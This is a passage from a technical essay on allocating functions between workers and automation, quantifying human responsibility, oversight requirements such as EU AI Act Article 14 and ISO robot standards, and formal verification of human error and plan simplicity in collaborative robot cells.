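| The arm lifts, detects hands and brakes, and the worker does the rest | 8 of 10 | 80% |
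| The arm also positions the housings | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| The arm also restarts itself | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The most coherent allocation is also the most dangerous, because it lets the arm restart itself, and the arm may do so while the worker is still reaching in. Kim acknowledges that the percentages depend partly on how the analyst draws the hierarchy, so they are useful only for comparing allocations within one model. Coherence is a sensible way to choose between equally safe allocations.

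The count of mismatches is more useful for safety. A mismatch occurs when one agent performs a function and another is responsible for the outcome, so the responsible agent has to monitor the other. Kim counts both the mismatches and the monitoring they create. Suppose the arm lifts 200 housings a shift, the worker is responsible for any that it drops, and watching a lift takes 5 seconds. The worker then has almost 17 minutes of monitoring per shift that a list of tasks would not show. If the worker skips it, the employer is holding them responsible for lifts that nobody watched.

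### Where the criteria disagree

Applied to four decisions in the cell, the proposals give different answers. The entries are one reasonable reading of each.

| Decision | Effects on people | Type of behaviour | Burden of proof | Team roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting housings | Arm, with practice for the worker | Arm | No answer | Arm, if the worker need not answer for drops |
| Braking for a hand | Doubtful, because of complacency | Arm | Arm | Arm |
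| Restarting after a stop | Worker, who then stays aware | Arm, if the rules are well tested | Worker | Arm for coherence, worker if responsible for safety |
| Diagnosing a housing that will not seat | Worker, with help | Worker, with help | No answer | Whoever seats the bearings |

The burden-of-proof rule covers only interventions made for safety, which leaves gaps. For example, lifting a housing does not make anyone safer in the next two seconds, so there is no safety gain to weigh against the worker's autonomy.

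The criteria conflict most sharply over restarting the arm. A restart follows simple rules, so it is a candidate for automation under Cummings's scheme, and giving it to the arm would make the roles tidier. But an automatic restart doesn't improve safety and could injure someone if the sensors miss a hand, so the burden of proof is the better guide here. This is consistent with existing standards. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) quotes an ISO requirement that after a detected failure, a robot may resume autonomous operation only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace.

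Only Goodrich and Boer include the time available in their rule, and even their rule does not exclude a warning that comes too late to use. A designer should therefore apply the nuclear engineers' time test first, whatever the other criteria favour. If a person has time to diagnose the problem and act, the designer can use the type of behaviour to choose a first allocation, then use the effects on people and the count of teamwork to work out what it will require of the worker.

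### Authority without influence

In a 2026 talk to aerospace engineers, Pritchett pointed out that under American rules a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for the flight (Aerospace America, 2026). She wants automation to detect when it is reaching its limits and request help, so that the pilot doesn't have to sit and wait for something to go wrong. Airline pilots still contribute a great deal, since something technical malfunctions on roughly 20 percent of normal flights and they usually deal with it.

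In other jobs, a person may approve every action and change almost nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. Let Z be the outcome, such as whether a weapon fires. The person's share of causal responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | machine) / H(Z).

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures unpredictability in bits. The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once an observer knows all of the machine's sensor readings, conclusions and recommendations. The share is 0 if the machine's output alone determines the outcome, and 1 if that output gives no information about it.

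If a machine recommends action in half of all cases, and a reviewer with the final word reverses its recommendations equally often in both directions, H(Z) is exactly 1 bit. The share then depends only on how often the reviewer disagrees.

| Recommendations reversed | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 100% |

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator has independent information, receives the machine's classification, and always makes the final decision. They described each party's ability by its sensitivity, which is the distance between the average signals from targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. A rational operator relies more on the machine as the machine's sensitivity rises relative to the operator's. When the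 machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share fell below 20 percent. When it was more than three times as sensitive, the share was close to zero, although the operator could still overrule every classification.

When the operator and the machine were equally accurate, the operator's share was 40 to 60 percent if their accuracy was high and 60 to 80 percent if it was low, because an operator has little reason to follow a poor machine's advice. The operator's share also rose when the operator weighed errors differently from the weapon's designers. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share was under 10 percent if their thresholds for firing were similar and 40 to 50 percent if the thresholds differed more than tenfold. An operator who considers a wrongful strike far worse than the designers did has good reason to ignore some of the weapon's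 advice.

The measure has limits that matter for safety. A high share is not evidence of good judgement, because a reviewer who tossed a coin for each case would have a share of 100 percent. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming a rational operator, but an engineer who computed the share from real records could not. Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes. Someone who reverses one recommendation in a hundred has a share of only 8 percent, even if that reversal saves a village. And because the model leaves out time, it gives the same share to an operator who must approve each shot and one who can only stop a shot that will otherwise go ahead, although these jobs are very different when there are two seconds to respond.

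The model is still useful for finding reviews that cannot work. If a worker approves each restart because a green lamp is lit, the approval adds no information beyond what the circuit behind the lamp already provides. A worker who looks into the cell before pressing the button may see a hand that the sensor missed. A designer who wants a person's approval to matter has to give that person independent information and the time to use it.

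### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 raised the question of what a final human decision amounts to. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

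According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

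A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That would be far too fast for one reviewer, but 20 people working around the clock would have almost half an hour for each target. The public does not know how many people reviewed the targets, what they could check independently or how often they rejected one. Amodei's statement is therefore compatible with a human share close to zero or close to one, and outsiders cannot tell whether more careful review would have saved the school.

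### What current rules require

Most rules require effective human oversight but don't specify how many seconds a person needs or how many cases one person can handle. Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, including NASA, the FAA and ISO. Of these, 100 concern communication and decision support, and only nine concern monitoring the person's performance. One FAA requirement is that adaptive automation should step in when the user ignores "a critical amount of information", but the designer has to find out how much that is. Another is that warnings of a coming failure should allow for the time the user needs to adjust, but it doesn't specify how long that is.

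All five specialists whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed considered it essential to monitor human performance but found it difficult. A robot can measure how fast someone works much more easily than whether they have understood the situation. This may explain why so few of the requirements cover it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article specifies a number of overseers only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it. The article sets no response time or maximum caseload, so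 a hospital would have to infer from the word "effectively" that a stop button is not enough for a radiologist given 300 scans an hour.

Under the Act, these duties were originally to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

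The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detail on how people and AI should work together in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which distinguishes systems that assist a person from those that work with one as a teammate. EASA asks applicants to define when the user will receive an explanation, taking into account how urgent the situation is. This is the right requirement for a pilot with little time, but EASA leaves the applicant to set the number of seconds.

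EASA took a firmer position on cockpit crew size. It commissioned a study of flights on which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot may fall asleep or become ill unnoticed, and has no colleague to catch mistakes. The resting pilot also needs time after waking to become fully alert. If that takes several minutes, the lone pilot or the aircraft must handle any emergency that requires a faster response.

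Robot safety rules contain far more numbers, though they describe how people move and not how they decide. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, took in material from an earlier specification on shared workspaces, ISO/TS 15066. One method in that specification keeps the robot far enough away to stop before a person can reach it. The required distance is

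vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + d + margins.

Here vₕ is the person's speed, vᵣ the robot's speed, Tᵣ the time the robot's safety system takes to react, Tₛ the time the robot takes to stop, and d the distance it covers while stopping. If nothing measures the person's speed, the designer assumes the person is moving towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

The arm in the cell moves at 1 metre per second and, under steady braking, stops within 0.2 metres in 0.4 seconds. If its safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the worker may be moving towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the required distance before margins is 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 1.1 metres. The worker's hand was 1.2 metres from the gripper, which leaves 0.1 metres to spare. The original time budget of one second assumed that the hand stayed still. If the worker is approaching at that speed, the gap closes at 2.6 metres per second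 and the spare distance is covered in 0.04 seconds. Any realistic margin for sensor error would use up that distance, so the arm should already be braking.

For this decision, the designer does not need to know how quickly the worker thinks, because the method never relies on the worker to stop the arm. The formula does not apply to decisions that depend on a person, such as whether it is safe to restart or how many arms one worker can supervise. The robot standard has no equivalent for those decisions of the minutes that nuclear engineers allow for diagnosis and action, so the designer has to measure what the workers can do.

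## How can human error be included in a formal safety check?

The separation formula keeps a robot away from a person without relying on that person, but a procedure for clearing a jam is safe only if the worker follows it or the designer has allowed for the steps people get wrong. Testing every combination of right and wrong steps on a real robot arm would be slow and dangerous, but a computer can check them using a model.

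Model checking automatically searches all states of a formal model for violations of a stated property. A state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks, and a transition is a step from one state to another. When the search finds a violation, it produces a counterexample, the sequence of states that led to it.

### Clearing a jam with and without a mistake

Suppose the worker in the assembly cell clears a jam in four steps: press "hold" to stop the arm, reach in and free the part, withdraw the hand, and press "run". The model tracks whether the arm is moving, whether the hand is inside and which step comes next, which gives 2 × 2 × 4, or 16, possible states. The arm must never move while a hand is inside:

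AG ¬(arm = moving ∧ hand = inside).

AG means "on every path, at every point", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A worker who never makes a mistake reaches only four of the 16 states, and all four are safe.

| Arm | Hand | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Outside | Press "hold" |
| Stopped | Outside | Reach in |
| Stopped | Inside | Withdraw |
| Stopped | Outside | Press "run" |

Now let the worker omit any one step. The model must also record whether the omission has happened yet, and the number of reachable states rises from 4 to 16. Two of them are unsafe. The shorter counterexample is a worker who forgets "hold" and reaches into the path of a moving arm. The longer one goes as follows:

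1. The worker presses "hold" and the arm stops.
2. The worker reaches in and frees the part.
3. The worker forgets to withdraw that hand.
4. The worker presses "run" with the other hand, and the arm moves.

Forgetting to reach in or to press "run" wastes time but hurts nobody.

A light curtain that stops the arm when a hand enters, and blocks "run" while the hand is inside, removes both unsafe paths from the model. But the exhaustive search covers only what the designer put into the model, and this model assumes that the arm stops instantly. The real arm takes half a second to stop, including the safety system's reaction time. If the designer adds a "braking" state, the shorter counterexample returns, because the hand can reach the arm while it is still slowing down. At 1.6 metres per second, a hand covers 0.8 metres in that half second, so the curtain must be at least that far from the arm's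 path.

### Generating mistakes from a task description

Most jobs have far more than four steps, and an engineer who adds mistakes by hand may leave out the one that matters. In their 2013 review, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe how to start from a task model instead. The task model breaks a job into activities and single actions, with conditions for when each may begin. Software then translates it into a form that a model checker can combine with models of the machine and its surroundings.

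A formal check can reveal a danger even when the task model includes no human error. In one example, a driver sets the cruise control, accelerates to get ahead of a merging car and stays at the higher speed. When a traffic light turns red, the driver takes a foot off the accelerator, but the car slows down only to its cruising speed and runs the light. All of the driver's actions are part of the normal task, and the danger comes from their order.

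Bolton and Bass helped develop two ways of adding human errors to a model automatically. One inserts mistakes such as omissions and repetitions at each action, and the other imitates slips of attention by changing how the person applies the task's conditions. The analyst sets a maximum number of errors. If the search finds no violation, no combination of up to that many errors of those kinds can make the model unsafe. The analyst needs no error rates and does not have to guess which mistakes matter. The methods uncovered problems with a radiation-therapy machine and a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers.

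*Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar approach to two real robot cells. It defines each timing error exactly, and the table illustrates these definitions with examples from the gearbox cell.

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The action is ready for at least a set time, but the worker never starts it | Leaving out a bolt |
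| Delay | The worker starts only after that time | Tightening the bolt late |
| Early start | The worker starts before the action's preconditions hold | Pressing "run" before withdrawing the hand |
| Early end | The worker stops before achieving the result | Leaving a bolt half tightened |
| Repetition | The worker carries on or starts again after achieving the result | Reaching back to a bearing that is already seated |
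| Intrusion | The worker starts an action from another task | Wiping the bench while the arm is lowering a housing |

The model also includes workers standing in the wrong place or performing an action badly. Contact between robot and worker does not automatically count as a failure. Each hazard has a risk of 0, 1 or 2. If the risk reaches 2, a protective measure such as slowing the arm must reduce it within a set time.

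One of the paths they found resembles the premature "run" in the gearbox cell. An operator stops the robot to inspect a part but signals it to resume while still walking over. Five time units later, the robot's arm is advancing towards the operator's head and arms. In another path, the operator repeats an inspection while the robot's arm is retracting and could be caught between it and the fixture that holds the part. In both cases, limits on the robot's force kept the risk acceptable.

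The larger of the two cells had a mobile robot and two operators. Askarpour and colleagues allowed at most four errors in a task of about 20 actions, and each check took between 320 and 480 seconds on a desktop computer. The checks covered 40 time units for one cell and 60 for the other, which is enough for several rounds of the task, but they would miss a mistake that takes longer to cause harm.

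Whether a limit of four errors is high enough depends on the worker. If each of 20 actions independently goes wrong 1 percent of the time, a worker makes more than four errors about once in 730,000 tasks. If a tired worker gets 10 percent of actions wrong, they make more than four errors in about 4 percent of tasks. Askarpour and colleagues also propose a limit that varies with expertise, attention and vigour, but it allows no errors from a worker who rates highly on all three. This is too optimistic, because alert experts also make mistakes. The model uses kinds of error from published classifications but doesn't include estimates of how likely each one is.

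### Mistakes that follow from goals and memory

Analysts can add an omission to a task model without explaining why anyone would make it. Paul Curzon, Rimvydas Rukšėnas and Ann Blandford worked on cognitive user models, in which mistakes follow from how a person pursues goals. The modelled person has goals, possible actions, and rules that link both to what the machine displays. This person may stop once the main goal is achieved, leaving out any remaining steps.

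Bolton and colleagues describe how this works with a cash machine. The customer's main goal is to get cash, and getting the card back is secondary. If the machine pays out first, the customer can take the money and leave without the card. Curzon and colleagues did not have to put this omission into the model, because it follows from the rule about goals. They then changed the design so that the customer must take the card before the cash comes out. They used a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct and check proofs, to show that the modelled customer could no longer make this mistake.

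The same reasoning helps in the robot cell. After freeing a part with a steel bar, a worker may leave the bar in the arm's path because the main goal has been achieved. If "run" works only when the bar is back in its holder, the worker has to put it away before restarting the arm.

Later versions of these models include mental load and how noticeable a signal is. Bolton and colleagues also describe separate work by Javaux on fading memory. He began with everything a pilot needs to know about an autopilot and let rarely used knowledge decay. In rare conditions, the modelled pilot then misunderstood what the autopilot was doing, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

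A designer can use a cognitive model to see why a mistake happens, which often suggests a remedy. But cognitive models are harder to build than task models, and the published examples mostly cover small machines such as cash dispensers and vending machines. Researchers have tested some formal cognitive models against people's behaviour in experiments, but in 2013 Bolton and colleagues knew of no study that compared the cognitive and task approaches. Any proof covers only people who follow the model's rules, so it would not cover a worker who leaves the bar inside because a colleague is about to use it.

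### A person who chooses with known probabilities

Unlike these checks, probabilistic model checking estimates how often harm will occur, by attaching a probability to each transition. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, used it to plan a robot's route around a pedestrian. They based the pedestrian on an existing model of how people walk along a pavement while avoiding obstacles and collecting litter.

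At each step, tables give a value to turning left, going straight and turning right, based on the nearest obstacle, piece of litter and path marker. The model weights these values by the importance of each goal and adds them up. A move with total x then has a probability proportional to

exp(x/τ).

This is Ortega and Braun's formula with an even default and β equal to 1/τ. In one example, the totals are 0.53 for left, 0.66 for straight and 0.30 for right. The pedestrian goes straight 84 percent of the time when τ is 0.075, but only 44 percent when τ is 0.5.

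When two obstacles are equally close, the tables don't determine which one the pedestrian is avoiding. In the example, choosing the other obstacle raises the 84 percent to 99 percent. Junges and colleagues leave such choices open and treat the problem as a game in which the robot chooses its own moves and an opponent makes every open choice about the pedestrian in the way that is worst for the robot. Solving the game gives the robot a strategy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation it can recognise, and the lowest probability that it will cross the area without a crash.

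This guarantee takes a lot of computing time. A grid of 8 by 8 squares with seven objects produced 16 million states, and the computer took 20 hours to build the model and three to check it. The model for an 11 by 11 grid took 198 hours to build. When Junges and colleagues let the robot settle the open questions in its own favour, they could use a more compact representation and build the larger model in 19 seconds, although checking it still took about four hours. This method is too optimistic for a safety check, because real pedestrians do not choose their actions to suit the robot.

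The pedestrian model was also of doubtful realism. Junges and colleagues report that the modeled pedestrian tended to walk in wavy lines, because the tables reward reaching path markers but do not penalize detours, and that it often walked off the grid. They had no suitable data on how people avoid moving robots, so when the pedestrian reacted to the robot at all, it treated the robot as a stationary obstacle. A robot strategy that works well with this model could therefore fail with a real person.

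Engineers have since used the method in practice, mostly for planning. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a 2025 survey, describes robots that repeat such calculations in their own control software as their maps change. It also covers work that incorporates deep-learning perception.

The probabilities themselves are also uncertain, so in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime* (2026), Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, including Junges, learn a range for each probability instead of a single number. Suppose a worker forgets "hold" in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 jams, and the light curtain independently fails once in 100,000 uses. The chance of the worker reaching into a moving arm is then between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million per jam. The method is not specific to human behaviour, but it would suit human error rates, which are rarely known precisely.

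### Tiredness and sampling

Fatigue builds up gradually, so a model with a few fixed states captures it poorly. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used a hybrid model, which combines distinct states such as walking and resting with quantities that change continuously. In their example, a robot leads a patient along a hospital corridor. While the patient walks, fatigue rises from 0 towards a maximum of 1:

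F = 1 − exp(−λt).

With λ at 0.005 per second, fatigue reaches 0.78 after 5 minutes of walking and 0.99 after 15. The robot stops at random moments, which lets the patient recover.

Lestingi and colleagues then used statistical model checking, which simulates the model many times and estimates a probability from the share of runs that violate the property. The estimated chance that the patient had collapsed from exhaustion while the robot was moving was negligible in the first five minutes but passed 90 percent after two hours. The experiment took about ten minutes on a two-core computer.

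Sampling is practical for large models because the number of runs depends on the required precision, not on the number of states. About 385 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, and about 9,600 to within 1 point. Rare accidents need many more runs. An engineer needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs. An exhaustive search gives a stronger guarantee if the model is small enough.

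The 90 percent figure is for a hypothetical patient, because Lestingi and colleagues chose the fatigue rate instead of measuring it. The robot also did not account for the patient's fatigue, and the result is still a good argument for a robot that does. Lestingi and colleagues suggest such a robot could watch for the patient falling behind, or read a heart-rate sensor, and stop in time.

The same group later added human error. *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2023) models a person who may ignore an instruction, act on impulse, take too long or return to normal speed when the robot has asked for caution. The person may also collapse before reaching full exhaustion, which becomes more likely as fatigue rises. A hospital manager can choose a profile such as "inattentive" and compare plans, for instance by changing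 the order in which the robot serves patients.

Those profiles still depend on a guess about how inattentive people are. *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior* (Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi) describes software that can improve this guess. It records what people do when the robot is in use, learns a new model of their actions from the records, and lets the designer repeat the check. This can correct estimates of how often common behaviour occurs fairly quickly, but dangerous mistakes are rare, so the records may contain too few of them to learn from.

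### When there are too many states

A frequent objection to model checking is that the number of states explodes as the model becomes more realistic. Askarpour and colleagues divided the floor of their larger cell into 23 regions with three heights each, or 69 places. A gripper, a head and a hand could occupy up to 69³, or about 330,000, combinations of places, even before the model tracked any actions. Including errors multiplies the possibilities further. If up to four of a task's 20 actions can each have one of six kinds of timing error, the task can go wrong in about 6.5 million ways.

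Model checkers can avoid examining all these combinations one by one. Bolton and colleagues describe techniques that represent many states compactly, exploit symmetry or remove detail. The jam-clearing model removes detail by recording only whether the hand is "inside" or "outside", rather than its exact position. If a simplified model allows everything the real cell can do, a proof that the model is safe also applies to the cell, though the simplification may produce false alarms.

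Theorem proving avoids listing the states. In 2013 it required highly trained experts to guide each proof, and Bolton and colleagues considered it less likely than model checking to uncover problems that nobody had anticipated. Researchers still use it. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which Abed, Rashid and Hasan applied it to physical contact between people and robots.

A whole factory has too many possible states to model exhaustively, a problem known as state explosion, but a designer can often model just the dangerous part of a job. A model of clearing a jam, in which the person might omit one step, needed 16 states, and checking it produced two useful counterexamples.

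### Does the modelled person behave like a real one?

The more serious objection is that the model may be wrong. A faulty model can hide real dangers and produce imaginary ones, and the human part is the hardest to get right. For example, a worker who learns that the light curtain always stops the arm may no longer press "hold" at all. The model represents this as a single lapse, but the worker now skips the step at every jam, leaving the curtain as the only protection.

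In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues test the same requirement with a formal model, a simulation and physical experiments, then investigate any disagreement between the results. In their example, a humanoid robot hands a person a part for a table they are building together. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the part, touching it and pulling on it. For factory use, Webster and colleagues required at least 95 percent of handovers to succeed.

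| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First formal model | Almost 100% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Ten volunteers, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Corrected simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Corrected formal model | 88.0% |

The first formal model did not include the possibility that the robot would drop the part, and the first simulation had the robot drop it far too often. In the experiments with volunteers, the robot dropped the part in 2 of 100 handovers. In the other 98, it failed seven times to detect the person's pull and three times to detect the position of the person's hand.

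Entering these sensor failures into the formal model barely changed its result, because the model let the sensors try again until they succeeded. Webster and colleagues changed it to allow one result per sensor in each handover. They also added the dropped parts and a software crash that had occurred in one of the 500 simulated runs but never in the experiments. The probability of success then became

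(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880.

An engineer who relied only on the first formal model would have approved a robot that falls well short of the requirement. The final close agreement between the simulation, the formal model and the experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because Webster and colleagues had adjusted both models to match the experiments. Testing the corrected models against new volunteers would show whether they can predict new results.

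The experiments also showed that the robot failed to start at the required restricted speed in 20 of 98 trials. The formal model could not represent this problem because it did not include speed.

Human error is almost absent from this example. The modelled person is always attentive, eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, and all of them practised until they had completed three handovers in a row. This matters most for the rule that the robot must not release the part to someone who is not ready. The formal model gave a probability of 1 that the robot would obey this rule, assuming that the sensors never mistake an unready person for a ready one. The experiments could not test that assumption because every volunteer was ready every time. In a better test, some volunteers would deliberately look away or let go at the wrong moment, with a part that is safe to drop.

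Recent work tries to make checking models against reality more routine. *AS2FM* (2025) presents software that generates a formal model from descriptions of a robot's control system, so engineers have less to translate by hand. In a test on an assembly robot, the model had only a 0.499 probability of satisfying the property about recovering from a dropped block, because the robot's program did not keep checking whether the block had fallen. Replacing one control element fixed this. The case study did not include a human, so the generated model reduces uncertainty only about the machine.

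Engineers must also choose the right properties to check. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) derives formal requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress. For a human-robot assembly cell, *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) recommends a cycle much like the one Webster and colleagues followed. If the real cell behaves differently from the model, engineers revise the human model, the rules of interaction or the time limits, and repeat until nothing needs to change. They could reach that point before a rare mistake has occurred, so the cycle should continue after the cell goes into production.

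The gearbox cell could supply the data easily, because its controller can log every button press and every broken beam. Engineers could then test whether the model, with its one permitted omission, can reproduce each recorded sequence. It cannot reproduce a sequence in which a worker presses "hold", then "run", and only then reaches in. If that sequence appeared in the log, the engineers would have to add early actions to the model and run the check again, even if the light curtain had stopped the arm in time.

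## How can we check that a safe plan is simple enough to carry out?

The checks for human error start from a procedure that somebody has already written. A designer can also have a computer search for a safe procedure, but the search may find one that is useless in practice. It might contain a thousand instructions, more than any worker could remember, or require a robot to travel twice as far as its battery allows.

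### What a group can guarantee

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman created alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) for stating what a group of agents can guarantee. An ATL model has states and transitions, like the model of clearing a jam. In each state every agent chooses an action, and the combination of actions determines the next state. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G safe

means that the agents in group A have a strategy that keeps the system safe at every point, whatever everyone else does. With F in place of G, it means that they can bring about a safe state sooner or later.

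A designer can run the same check with different groups to find out whose cooperation safety depends on. If the formula is true when A contains only the robot arm, the arm can keep the assembly cell safe whatever the worker does. If it is true only when A contains both the arm and the worker, safety also depends on the worker, and the designer needs to know how hard the worker's part of the plan is to carry out.

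Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can't be used to check whether a plan is simple enough, because a strategy in ATL can be any table with an action for every state. In *Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano give the example of a ticket machine, where the formula "the customer can get a ticket" is true in ATL even if the simplest strategy for buying one has millions of clauses.

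### A limit on the length of the plan

Jamroga, Malvone and Murano therefore consider only what they call natural strategies. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent goes down the list and takes the action of the first rule whose condition holds. The last rule is always "otherwise, do this", so the agent is never without an action. The size of the list is the number of symbols in its conditions, leaving out brackets. Each property, each "not", "and" or "or", and the final "otherwise" counts as one. In their logic, NatATL, the formula

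⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k G safe

means that group A can guarantee safety with rules whose total size is at most k.

Their first list for the ticket machine is:

1. If you have no ticket, have not selected one, have not paid and see no error, select a ticket.
2. If you have selected a ticket, pay.
3. Otherwise, wait.

The first condition has 11 symbols (four properties, four "nots" and three "ands"), so the list has size 13. A list that puts the exceptions first produces the same behaviour but has size 5: if paid, wait; if you have the ticket, wait; if there is an error, wait; if selected, pay; otherwise, select. No list of size 4 works, so the formula is true for k = 5 and false for k = 4.

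Conditions can refer only to properties that the modeller has named, so sometimes no list of rules works, however long. In another of Jamroga and colleagues' examples, a robber inside a bank must enter a code that is either 0 or 1, and no named property shows which. The robber can succeed under ATL because the table has separate entries for the two states, but no rule list can separate them. A worker has the same problem if two faults that need opposite responses light the same lamp.

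Some plans also depend on what happened earlier. Jamroga and colleagues describe a robot footballer that should lob the ball if the goalkeeper has moved forward and shoot straight if not. By the time it kicks, the current state no longer shows what the goalkeeper did, so the robot needs rules that refer to the past. Similarly, a worker may have to remember whether they pressed "hold". A lamp that stays lit after "hold" would remove that need.

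### Three stop buttons or one

Suppose the assembly cell has three emergency buttons. An empty arm moves fast, and only "cut power" stops it in time. If the gripper holds a housing, cutting the power would drop it, so the worker must press "freeze", which stops the arm with its motors on. If the arm is already pressing on somebody, the worker must press "back off" to release them. The panel has one lamp for an alarm, one for contact with a person, which always comes with an alarm, and one for a loaded gripper. The worker has to keep everyone unhurt without stopping the arm when there is no alarm. This list works:

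1. If there is no alarm, wait.
2. If the arm is touching a person, press "back off".
3. If the gripper is loaded, press "freeze".
4. Otherwise, press "cut power".

"No alarm" has two symbols and the other conditions have one each, so the size is 5 and the formula is true for k = 5. It is false for k = 2, because a list of that size has room for only one lamp and "otherwise", which gives at most two actions, and the worker needs four. Size 4 is also too small, because each rule could then use only one lamp, and the "loaded" lamp is also lit during normal lifting, when the worker should wait.

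If the employer has decided that a startled worker can manage only k = 2, the check fails and the designer has to change the cell.

| Design | Worker's rules | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Three buttons, lamps show the arm's condition | The four rules above | 5 |
| Three buttons, a lamp beside each shows when to press it | One rule for each lamp; otherwise, wait | 4 |
| One button, and the controller chooses how to stop | If there is an alarm, press; otherwise, wait | 2 |
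| The controller stops the arm by itself | Wait | 1 |

Better lamps shorten the list by only one symbol, because the worker still has to choose among three buttons. To reach k = 2, the designer has to let the machine's controller choose how to stop, which requires controller rules with a total size of 3. NatATL adds up the sizes for everyone in a group, so checking the worker and controller together would give 5 again. That sum treats a symbol in a program as being as hard to handle as one in a worker's head. The designer should instead build the controller's rules into the model and apply the bound only to the worker.

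The size of a list also doesn't account for time. The one-button design may be good enough if the alarm comes ten seconds before harm, but only the automatic stop is good enough under the original one-second limit.

Designers can also use the bound to show that something harmful is complicated. Jamroga and colleagues suggest checking that a voter and a briber have no simple way to prove how the voter voted and exchange the money. An employer could likewise check that no short list of actions disables the light curtain, though a long list would give little protection if someone posted it on the machine.

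### Searching for the shortest list

For a fixed k, the time needed to check a NatATL formula grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the model, but it grows much faster with k. With ten symbols and four actions, there are at most 3,200 lists of size 2, but up to 1.6 billion of size 5 and 5 billion billion of size 10. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019), in *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information*, found that checking usually gets no harder when agents cannot see the whole state, as is normal for a worker.

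*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) presents the first tool for NatATL, built as part of VITAMIN, an open-source model checker. The tool generates rule lists, starting with the smallest. For each list, it deletes every transition that conflicts with the rules and runs an ordinary model check on what remains. It stops at the first list that works, so the designer gets a shortest safe plan as well as confirmation that one exists.

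Confirming that no safe plan fits within the bound takes longer, because the tool has to try every list up to that bound. Aruta, Malvone and Murano save some of this work by checking the plain ATL formula first. If no strategy of any length exists, the search can end there. This shortcut does not help with the three-button panel at k = 2, where a safe plan exists but is too long.

They recommend a k of no more than 10 for one agent when running the tool on a laptop, and a lower limit for several agents. For rules about the past, they limited the history to five steps. They also report steady response times for models with millions of states, which is hard to believe. The tool stores the model as a matrix with a row and a column for each state, so a million states would need a trillion entries, far more than would fit in the laptop's 16 GB of memory.

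A newer approach uses a language model to generate candidate lists. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), Aruta, Malvone and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B a description of the system and the goal, and used VITAMIN to check each list it produced. They compared the running times of this method with those of *NatSTV* (2025), a tool that searches for natural strategies with heuristics.

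| Tool | States | Agents in the group | Largest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 seconds |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 96 seconds |
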